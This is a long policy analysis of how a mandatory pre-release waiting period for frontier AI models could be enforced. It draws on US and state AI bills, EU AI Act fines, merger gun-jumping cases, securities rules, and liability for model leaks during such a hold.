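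The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the draft text followed within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

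The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Unlike the daily fines, this liability would depend on the harm done. It would be the same whether or not the developer had waited out every review, so the rule would encourage care but discourage early release only indirectly.

Trahan's revision is the least demanding of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the revision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

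### What the states have enacted

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three states that have enacted laws on the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois. It describes these laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a rule against releasing too early would be a different sort of law.

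California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, which borrowed much of its wording, it requires a report on a new model no later than the day of release. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that published its report a year late could argue that it had committed one violation and owed at most $1 million. The federal bill would allow up to $365 million for the same delay.

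The California penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company with a very capable model and few customers has reporting duties under the law but faces no fine under this clause for ignoring them. The state is still working out how to apply the Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

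One part of SB 53 could help enforce a hold that a developer imposes on itself. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. Suppose a company wrote that it would give government testers 30 days with every new model before release. Releasing on day 20 would then violate state law, even though no statute mentions 30 days. The company could avoid the fine by leaving the promise out of its framework or by changing it before the release. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so the explanation could appear after the model did.

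In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had complied. The dispute depended on how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could revise. Under a statutory hold, compliance would depend instead on whether the required time had passed before release.

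The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Under the original ban, the state would have had to prove in court that a model was unreasonably risky. Enforcing a hold would not require that proof.

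Illinois followed in 2026, when its legislature passed a bill on advanced models weeks before the first Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. Trahan's office said it had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. If one of those proposals passed in that form, a developer that released a model early could face a federal penalty for the release and a state penalty for the missing report.

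### The European Union's fines

The EU's AI Act uses the turnover-based approach of European merger law. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Providers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

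The AI Act's fixed sum addresses the merger rule's weakness against companies that sell very little. A company with €1 million in sales could owe €15 million. Once sales pass €500 million, the maximum becomes 3% of sales. For a company with €20 billion in sales, that is €600 million. An American developer paying $1 million a day would take more than a year and a half to reach that amount.

The Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model reaches, or is certain to reach, the level of computing power at which the law presumes "systemic risk". But the provider doesn't have to wait after giving notice. It can put the model on the market the next day, as long as it meets its other duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks. For mergers, the EU imposes separate duties to notify and to wait.

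The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to supply documents, supplies misleading ones, denies access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. The fines can therefore apply to the most capable open-weight models, which are the ones a hold would be for.

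### Whether a court or an agency imposes the fine

The Commission imposes fines itself, and a company that objects must appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Most of the American AI laws and bills instead require a lawsuit, as American merger law does. In California and New York, the state attorney general sues for the penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state sues.

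The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not say who would enforce its fine. Under federal law, when Congress creates a civil fine without specifying how to recover it, the government may sue for it in court. This fine too would therefore probably go before a judge. But the bill's phrase "shall be fined" is also common in criminal statutes, so a developer might question whether the case was civil or criminal.

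The 2024 bill was the exception. It told the Under Secretary of Commerce to "issue a fine", with no hearing beforehand and no appeal designed for fines. This power saves an agency years, because it already has the notice and knows the release date, so it could issue the fine within weeks, while the early release was still earning money.

The Supreme Court made this route much riskier in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in June 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before one of its own administrative judges, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial in federal court. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "suits at common law", the older body of judge-made law. The majority reasoned that historically only courts of law could impose a penalty meant to punish and deter,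 and that the Commission's claim closely resembled a common-law fraud suit.

A fine for breaking a hold shares the first feature, since a penalty of $1 million a day is meant to deter, not to compensate. The second feature is harder to find, because the common law never required anyone to keep a product off the market for 30 days after telling the government about it. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed a federal agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. In *Jarkesy*, the Court read that precedent narrowly but did not overrule it. A government lawyer defending agency fines for early release would rely on *Atlas Roofing*. A developer would answer that the offense amounts to negligence, since the purpose of a hold is to stop companies from carelessly exposing the public to risk.

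Appeals courts have disagreed about how far *Jarkesy* reaches. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for failing to protect customers' location data, and compared the offense to negligence. The Second Circuit upheld a similar fine of about $47 million against Verizon. It reasoned that Verizon could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases. Defenders of the 2024 AI bill might have used the Second Circuit's reasoning, because the bill also let the Attorney General go to court to enforce it.

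Requiring the government to sue in court from the start avoids the constitutional problem, and it may cause less delay in a hold case than in others. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury decides whether the defendant is liable for a civil penalty, and the judge then sets the amount. In a hold case, the jury would mostly have to decide whether the hold covered the model and when the developer released it.

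A court-based fine depends on a prosecutor who wants to bring the case. The AI companies deal constantly with the White House, and the President can fire the Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act reduces the dependence on the Attorney General by letting state attorneys general sue for the same penalty, which merger law does not. But a federal suit over the same violations blocks new state suits while it is pending and halts any already filed. The halted suits resume only if the federal case is dismissed without resolving the claims. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue quickly and settle for a small payment.

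## Whether a staged preview counts as a release

Developers seldom release a model to everyone at once. Safety testers may get it first, then chosen partners, then paying customers and finally the public. A hold has to specify which of these steps must wait. If it bars only the public release, a developer could sell the model to its 50 largest customers on the first day of the hold. If it bars every step, nobody outside the company and the government can look for faults in the model until the hold ends.

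Merger law has a similar problem, because companies need to plan a merger before they are allowed to carry it out. Courts and agencies in Europe and the United States have spent years working out where planning ends and carrying out the merger begins.

### Preparation and control in European merger law

The leading European case on preparation came from Denmark. In November 2013 KPMG's Danish accounting business agreed to merge with a competitor, Ernst & Young (EY). The same day, the Danish firm gave notice that it would leave KPMG's international network, which it belonged to under a cooperation agreement. The Danish competition authority did not clear the merger until May 2014. It later decided that the notice had broken the duty to wait, because the firm could not easily take it back and the market might react during the review.

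EY challenged the decision, and a Danish court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the duty to wait covers. According to Lexxion's *2018:371 Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet*, the Court ruled in 2018 that a step carries out a merger early only if it contributes, wholly or partly, to a change in control of the target. Leaving the network was not such a step, because it gave EY no say over the Danish firm. The Court added that any effect on the market was irrelevant. The change in control must also be "on a lasting basis", a phrase Cleary Gottlieb traces to the Merger Regulation's definition of a merger.

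Applied to AI, this test would let a developer use the hold to rent servers, train its sales staff, announce the model and sign contracts that start on day 31. These steps could move share prices and make competitors hurry, but none of them lets an outsider use the model.

Altice, the telecommunications group that the European Commission fined €124.5 million in 2018, did much more than prepare for a takeover. It agreed to buy PT Portugal, a Portuguese operator, in December 2014, and the Commission cleared the purchase the following April. In the meantime, the contract let Altice veto many of PT Portugal's decisions, including those on prices. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) reports that Altice also told PT Portugal how to negotiate certain contracts and took a direct part in one of its promotional campaigns. PT Portugal gave Altice detailed,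 current information that only a parent company would have been entitled to see. The Commission began investigating after the press reported contacts between the two companies' executives.

Altice appealed twice, but the courts only reduced its fine from €124.5 million to about €115 million. The original fine consisted of €62.25 million for failing to notify in time and €62.25 million for failing to wait. In 2021 the General Court cut the first amount by 10% because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing it. In November 2023 the Court of Justice cut that amount further, to €52.9 million, because the Commission had not explained why a breach that happens at one moment should be fined as much as one that continues for months.

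The Court of Justice also settled how much control breaks the rule. White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* explains that a buyer is in breach once it can exercise decisive influence, even if it never does, so signing a contract with overly broad vetoes can be a breach in itself. Altice's vetoes would have expired when the deal closed, but this was no defense, because a step that contributes to a lasting change in control may itself be temporary. A buyer may still hold the vetoes it needs to protect the value of what it is buying.

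A hold could treat access in the same way. A customer with a working login on day 5 would count as having the model even if it had never sent a request, so investigators would not need to reconstruct how the customer used it. The requirement of a lasting change would work badly for a hold, because a user could spend a one-week preview finding security holes in a bank's software and keep the list after losing access to the model.

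### The American test and walled-off teams

In the United States, the test is beneficial ownership, which a buyer can gain simply by running the target. The complaint in *United States of America v. Flakeboard America Limited* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014), the particleboard case, describes how this can happen even under a careful contract.

Flakeboard and SierraPine's contract required SierraPine to close one of its mills after the waiting period had ended, just before they completed the deal. Within two days of announcing the deal, SierraPine ran into a labor issue that was likely to force it to disclose the closure early. Flakeboard could have prevented this by dropping its demand that the mill close, but it refused. SierraPine then gave Flakeboard a list of the mill's customers and what each one bought, and Flakeboard passed the list to its sales staff. SierraPine delayed its press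 release by a day so that Flakeboard's sales staff could prepare to call those customers. The mill stopped production on March 13, 2014, but the government dated the violation from about January 17, around the time the labor issue arose.

An AI preview could go wrong in much the same way. A developer and a customer might sign an agreement that allows only testing, but the customer's staff might then start relying on the model for their daily work. Under the American approach, an investigator would look at what they did, and the wording of the agreement would not excuse it.

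Merging companies still need to exchange information, and FTC staff have published advice on doing so safely. The usual method is a "clean team", a small group that may see the other company's secrets but has no role in its own company's pricing or strategy. The staff also suggest blocking downloads and emailing of the files, giving managers only combined figures that a lawyer has reviewed, and making recipients destroy the material afterwards. As a sale narrows from many bidders to a few, bidders can see more information under stronger protection. Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record-Breaking Gun-Jumping Fine* argues that a clean team would have spared XCL the information-sharing part of the case against it.

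A clean team doesn't protect a buyer that has started making the target's decisions. FTC staff cite a 2002 case against the software company Computer Associates, whose merger agreement required the seller to get its approval before offering any customer more than 20% off the list price.

Previews could use the clean team model almost unchanged. During a hold, a bank's security staff could try a new model on the bank's own systems, using access they could not share, while its traders and product teams waited for the release. The staff would report how the model performed and which flaws the bank needed to fix.

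### What a company may say before it sells shares

In securities law, gun-jumping means something closer to a preview. A company must register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the American public. The Securities Act of 1933 forbids the company even to offer the shares until it files the registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest. In 2004 a magazine published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back at the original price for up to a year if a court found a violation.

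A company can't stop talking altogether, so the SEC has written exemptions, several of which appear in CustomsMobile's copy of its rules. Rule 163A covers statements made more than 30 days before filing if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them from circulating later. Rule 168 lets a company that already reports to the SEC keep publishing the factual business information it regularly releases.

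The closest match to an AI preview is Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019. According to the SEC's proposal, the rule lets a company ask large professional investors, before or after filing, whether they might be interested in an offering. The company still may not sell to them. Most of these investors are institutions that manage at least $100 million in securities. Smaller companies preparing to go public had been allowed to do this since 2012, and the rule extended this permission to all other companies.

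The exemption rests on the idea that large investors can look after themselves. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because the main danger of a preview is to people other than its recipients. A fund with $100 million can judge whether a share is overpriced, but its size is no evidence that it can keep hackers out of its account or that all its employees are honest. Like the rule, a hold could allow previews only for a defined class of recipients and a limited purpose, but recipients would have to qualify based on their security.

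A hold also does not need to restrict publicity. Although advertising shares early can mislead buyers, announcing a model early may usefully warn software companies to repair their systems.

### How AI laws and bills define a release

A hold would probably start from a definition of release that legislators wrote for another duty, such as publishing a report. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate has the broadest of these definitions. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model if it acts to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" the model "outside the custody of the developer", with no exception for evaluators. If a hold used these words, a developer that hired a security firm to attack its model on day 3 of the hold could be in breach.

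The phrase about custody is also ambiguous. People who use a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers, and the model never leaves those servers, so the developer could argue that it keeps custody however many people use the model. A court would probably disagree, since the bill treats selling and providing access as separate acts from releasing, but a bill with a minimum fine of $1 million a day shouldn't leave the point open.

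The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 define deployment more narrowly. Under both, a developer deploys a model by making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", in the wording of the U.S. House of Representatives text. Both exclude access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model, so a developer may bring in outside testers without deploying the model. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment either, because staff are not third parties.

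The House bill treats a confidential preview as a deployment and has separate rules for internal use. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks that internal use creates, normally every three months. A federally licensed independent organization would have to assess how the very largest developers manage those risks.

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties for these models to "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company that hopes to sell a model later would therefore not avoid these duties by running its pilot for free. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its preamble also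 excludes models used only for a company's internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

The word "first" would cause trouble in a hold because a model can be placed on the market only once. If a preview for one customer counts, the developer has to wait before that preview but can then release the model to the public without a second wait. A hold meant to delay the public release would have to apply explicitly to that step as well.

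The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute by a former White House adviser, distinguishes releases by "distribution mode", including publishing weights, hosting a model and installing it on users' devices. In lawsuits over harm, courts would consider the mode and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system. Under the draft, a developer's safety framework should also describe any staged access, such as a limited preview that widens once the model meets set criteria. The draft contains no hold, but a law with one could use the same list of modes to set stricter rules for previews in which the developer gives up control.

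### The executive order and two previews in 2026

Access for the government's own testers is not generally treated as a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to a Commerce Department testing center before Executive Order 14409, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order's voluntary window starts when the government gets access to a model and ends when the developer releases it to trusted partners.

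A hold that copied this wording would treat the preview as the release. The developer would have to wait before giving the partners access, but it could open the model to the public an hour after that, because the order sets no minimum length for the partner stage. The partners would then have almost no time to prepare. If the hold instead ran until the public release and allowed a partner preview during it, the partners could prepare while the government tested the model.

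That preview could reach many organizations. Another part of the Federal Register text directs the Department of Homeland Security to help provide cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Community banks alone number in the thousands. The order calls for protection against leaks and disloyal insiders when the government has a model, but sets no such conditions for the partners.

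Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said posed too great a cybersecurity threat for a public release. Before the order existed, Anthropic had given only selected organizations access, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. This would probably count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the organizations were using the model and any evaluation of it was secondary. A hold with that definition and no further exception would have blocked the kind of preview that gives defenders a head start.

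OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government helped choose them. On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request for a staged release came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The earliest of the withheld emails naming approved partners is dated June 25.

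An approval list would make a hold easier to enforce. If a company not on the list had access on day 12, the developer would have broken the hold, and nobody would need to argue about the meaning of "deploy". But the list would also let officials decide which bank or software company gets a powerful tool before its competitors. Without published criteria, a rejected customer couldn't tell whether officials doubted its security or preferred someone else.

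### Five possible rules

A law that didn't rely on case-by-case approval would need a general rule for what counts as a release. The table applies five candidate rules to five awkward cases.

| Access counts as a release if… | Paid pilot with 50 firms | Anonymous entry on a public leaderboard | Use by the developer's own staff | Weights handed to a cloud partner | Paper with full training details |
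|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it reaches more than a set number of users | Depends whether firms or people count | Yes | Yes, at a large company | No, until customers use it | No |
| the user pays for it | Yes | No | No | Not if the developer is renting servers | No |
| the weights leave the developer | No, if hosted | No | No | Yes | No |
| the developer can't revoke it | No, if hosted | No | No | Depends who controls the copy | No, since it gives no access |
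| its main purpose isn't development or evaluation | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for everyday work | Depends what the partner does with it | No |

A limit on the number of users is simple to state, and a preview on the leaderboard would exceed it. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger, because one hostile user can do more harm than ten thousand students, and one business customer can build the model into a product with millions of users. A limit would also hamper ordinary product testing. A developer needs many people using a model at once to learn whether its servers can handle the load, and speakers of many languages to learn which languages the model handles badly.

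Payment is easy to prove from invoices, but a rule based on payment would miss most open-weight releases, because developers usually give the weights away. It would also favor rich companies, which can afford free previews, over start-ups that need income from their first customers. Who pays whom is still useful evidence, because a developer normally pays a security firm to test a model, whereas a customer pays the developer to use it.

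A rule about the transfer of weights would cover the releases that no one can reverse, but it would let a developer open a hosted model to the public on day 1. It would also hinder routine engineering and research. Many developers rent their servers, so their weights are already on another company's machines. Chipmakers may need a copy before launch to make the model run well on their hardware, and some outside researchers need one to study how the model works internally.

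If a preview counted as a release only when the developer could not revoke access, the hold would not restrict hosted models at all, because their developers can switch them off at any time. Yet switching off a model doesn't take back what people have already made with it, such as a list of software flaws or a collection of answers for training a competing model. Open-weight developers, meanwhile, could not send anyone a copy until the hold ended.

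The purpose rule, which the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use, protects safety testing better than the other rules, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Nearly every early customer sends back comments, so a developer could describe a sales pilot as an evaluation. A journalist given early access to review the model is also evaluating it in the ordinary sense of the word. The government would need contracts and internal emails to prove the main purpose, as in a gun-jumping case. The rule would also hurt honest developers, because their customers could not adapt their software to the new model or train their support staff until the hold was over.

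### A broad rule with a narrow exemption

None of the five rules works well alone, so a law would probably do better to count any access by someone outside the company and the government as a release, then exempt testing under conditions that officials can check. The developer could have to give the government each tester's name before granting access and keep the model on servers it controls. The testers would work as a clean team and agree in writing to use the model only for testing. A second exemption could cover defenders such as banks and utilities, chosen under published criteria. Approved users may still let in people who have no permission, and the law would have to specify who is at fault when that happens.

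Under such a law, the paid pilot would be an early release because the 50 firms would be using the model for their own business, even if their security was excellent. Making the pilot free or limiting it to a month wouldn't change that. If some of the firms also ran critical infrastructure, their security staff could get access under the second exemption, but their other staff would have to wait.

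The leaderboard is a harder case because the developer may sincerely want to evaluate its model. On sites such as LMArena, visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use the votes to judge models they haven't released. In May 2024 OpenAI confirmed that a mystery model on the site, then called Chatbot Arena, had been a version of GPT-4o, which it released that month. But anyone with a web browser can ask such a model for help with an attack. Because the developer can't name the users in advance, the entry would count as a release. Developers would lose a cheap source of honest opinions, though they could pay a closed panel of known people to do the same job.

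Use by the developer's own staff would not be a release, even at a company with 100,000 employees. Internal use can still be dangerous, since a careless employee could point a model at the wrong computer system, but a hold is a poor remedy because the developer needs to run the model to test and repair it. The law would have to define staff, because developers also employ contractors and share technology with related companies. Ball's draft treats a company as an affiliate of another if it controls 25% of the other's votes. If a hold exempted such affiliates, a cloud company with a quarter of a developer's votes could use the model internally from the first day.

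The European idea of possible influence is useful for judging a cloud partner that is not an affiliate. A cloud company gains use of the model once it may run the model for itself or offer it to its own customers, even if it hasn't started. It gains no such use if it stores the weights and runs them only on the developer's instructions. Either kind of company could still prepare for launch by storing encrypted weights while the developer keeps the key until day 31. Video game publishers already do something similar when they let customers download an encrypted game before release.

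The hold should not cover the published paper. A reader with the full training details would still need suitable data, a very large number of chips and probably months of training to produce a comparable model, so the paper is unlikely to let anyone do so within 30 days. Banning publication would also harm science and be legally doubtful. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and the case for protecting a scientific paper is stronger. The exception would be a paper published with a file that lets readers reconstruct the model. If a developer built its model by adjusting weights that were already public, a small file listing the adjustments would let any reader do this in minutes. Posting that file would be an open-weight release, whatever the developer called it.

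Drafters won't foresee every case, so a developer would need a way to ask before it acts. The FTC has an office that answers informal questions from companies unsure whether a merger needs a filing. An AI regulator could do the same for previews and publish its answers without naming the developer. A developer that described its plan accurately and followed the answer would have a good defense against a fine.

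## Who answers for a leak during a hold

A model can leak while its developer is observing a legally required hold. A hacker may steal it, or a tester may share a password. The public then faces much the same danger as after an early release, although the developer didn't choose to release the model. Lawmakers who impose a hold have to decide whether the developer is still liable, and how officials can tell a real leak from a release that the developer arranged and then blamed on someone else.

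### Information, access and weights

News reports use "leak" for outsiders getting information about a model, access to it, or its weights. Anthropic lost control of information about Claude Mythos Preview first and of access to it later. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly readable database, from which Fortune learned that the model existed. Nobody could run the model with those details, so a lapse like this wouldn't break a hold.

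In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. None of these reports mentions stolen weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out.

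In a smaller accident in 2026, OpenAI's internal menu of models briefly went live, and developers tried the unreleased GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

The best-documented leaks of weights are older. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on March 3. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users share files between their own computers without a central host. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their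 own machines.

At the end of January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. According to The Decoder, it equaled or beat the best model the French developer Mistral had published in most early tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He didn't demand its removal, and only suggested on the download page that the poster might credit Mistral.

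Some apparent leaks may be fake. In November 2026, burner22, an anonymous user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted what they called a half-trained Anthropic model. The evidence given in *numbat* is a codename from an earlier leak of Anthropic's software and a set of files that fit together without errors, both of which someone with no connection to Anthropic could have produced. The page still showed 5,846 downloads in a month. Before officials could fine anyone over such a file, they would have to find out whether it was genuine, and often only the developer can tell them.

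### Who has broken the hold

If an outsider breaks in and copies the weights, the outsider has committed a crime, but the developer hasn't released the model in the ordinary sense. The theft hardly counts as making the model available, which is the test in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. To hold the developer responsible, a law would need to impose a separate duty to keep the model secure until the hold ends. The evidence would come from login records, traces of malicious software and network traffic. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so copying them should show up in the traffic records if the developer keeps any.

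When an employee lets the model out, responsibility depends on whether the employee was doing the company's work. American courts generally hold employers responsible for what their staff do within the scope of the job. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted them a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. During a hold, that would be an early release by the company, even if it was an accident. An engineer who smuggles weights out against company policy is closer to a thief. Investigators would want to know who approved the upload, which account made it, and whether the engineer hid it from colleagues.

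When a model leaks through a preview partner, who is at fault depends largely on what the developer was allowed to share. If the law exempts only testing on the developer's own servers, the developer breaks the hold by sending a partner the weights, and nobody has to find out who passed them on. Meta gave out weights in 2023, and Mistral apparently did so before the 2024 leak. If the developer kept to the rules and a partner's employee shared a login, the partner is at fault. The law would have to bind partners directly, because under a contract only the developer could sue them.

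A watermark, an identifying mark hidden in the model, can show whose copy escaped if each recipient gets a different one. Mensch said the leaked Mistral copy had a watermark, according to VentureBeat. Login records serve the same purpose for a hosted model. Tracing gets harder as the list of partners grows. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that this probably meant thousands of people, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

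A developer that stages a leak breaks the hold just as it would by openly posting the weights. People are quick to suspect this. Before Mensch's statement, some users thought Mistral had leaked Miqu itself, since it was known for releasing models unannounced. In its June letter to Meta about LLaMA, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

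A motive like that is weak evidence. Meta's takedown requests suggest that it had not planned the leak, though a company that had would probably send them too. Stronger evidence would be a sales campaign timed to the leak, a payment to the person who posted the files, or a message telling staff to leave an account open. This evidence would be in the developer's own records, so officials would need both the power to demand them and a reason to look. In the Edwards merger case, the alleged evasion came to light while the FTC was investigating a different deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*.

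### Three liability rules

Under strict liability, a developer pays for any leak of its model during the hold, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its security fell below a required standard. A compromise is to keep strict liability but greatly reduce what the developer pays if it reports the leak promptly.

An invented example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose the fine for a leak is $40 million, and $3 million of extra security would cut the chance of a leak during the hold from 10% to 5%. The negligence standard requires that extra security. Relief reduces the fine to $10 million. Some leaks are invisible to the public, such as when a foreign spy secretly takes a copy. Officials discover 40% of those leaks if the developer doesn't report them.

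| Rule | Average fine saved by the extra security | Cost of reporting a hidden leak | Average cost of keeping quiet | Cost of a staged leak that fools officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $40 million | $16 million | $40 million |
| Negligence, standard met | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligence, standard not met | – | $40 million | $16 million | $40 million |
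| Strict liability with relief | $0.5 million | $10 million | $16 million | $10 million |

The savings in the second column assume that officials learn of the leak. A developer that cared just about the fine would buy the extra security only under the negligence rule, because meeting the standard would remove the entire 10% risk of a $40 million fine. Under strict liability, it would still be fined for any leak that happened despite the extra security. But strict liability rewards any measure that costs less than it saves, including measures regulators haven't thought of, while a negligence rule gives no reason to exceed the standard. Developers already have reasons to guard weights that were expensive to train, and a fine adds to them.

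Strict liability discourages developers from reporting thefts. A developer that discovers a hidden theft would pay $40 million if it reported the theft and $16 million on average if it stayed silent. Relief makes reporting cheaper than silence, but it also removes most of the reward for good security. A better design might keep the fine at $40 million for developers that report and raise it to $120 million for those that don't. Silence would then cost $48 million on average, and the extra security would still save $2 million. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer can report freely, but a careless one has reason to stay silent or lose its records. The law could presume negligence when records are missing.

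Developers have the most reason to stage a leak under the negligence rule, because one with excellent security on paper could leak its own model and pay nothing. Relief for prompt reporting can also be abused, since a developer that plans a leak can report it within minutes, faster than any real victim. Only strict liability without relief removes the temptation, provided the fine is the same as for an open early release.

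Plain strict liability has serious drawbacks, though. A careful company would be fined even if a foreign intelligence service stole its model. Strict liability would also discourage previews for banks and utilities, since each user is another person who could leak the model. In their letter, the senators instead took a negligence approach, arguing that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how little protection the release had. They also asked how Meta had vetted researchers and why it hadn't kept the model on its own servers.

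A negligence rule works only if someone writes the standard. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have required a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, follow its own plan, and hire an outside auditor every year. As under SB 53, a developer could have promised little in its plan. A government standard would be harder to weaken, and it should cover logins and contractors as well as weights, since the Mythos group got in through a contractor.

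### Forgiveness for a first missed merger filing

American merger law comes close to strict liability with relief. Its penalty clause requires no fault. But according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies generally won't seek penalties for an inadvertent failure to file if the company files promptly after discovering it, gives an acceptable explanation and has not violated the Act before. The FTC also considers whether the company gained anything from the violation and whether it has taken adequate steps to prevent another.

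Companies made 31 of these late "corrective" filings in fiscal 2025, a year with 2,006 reported transactions. The agencies brought three penalty cases that year, none over a simple oversight. One concerned the gun-jumping by XCL and its partners, another a company's false certification that it had fully answered the government's questions, and the third a series of alleged violations by the investment firm KKR that included altering documents.

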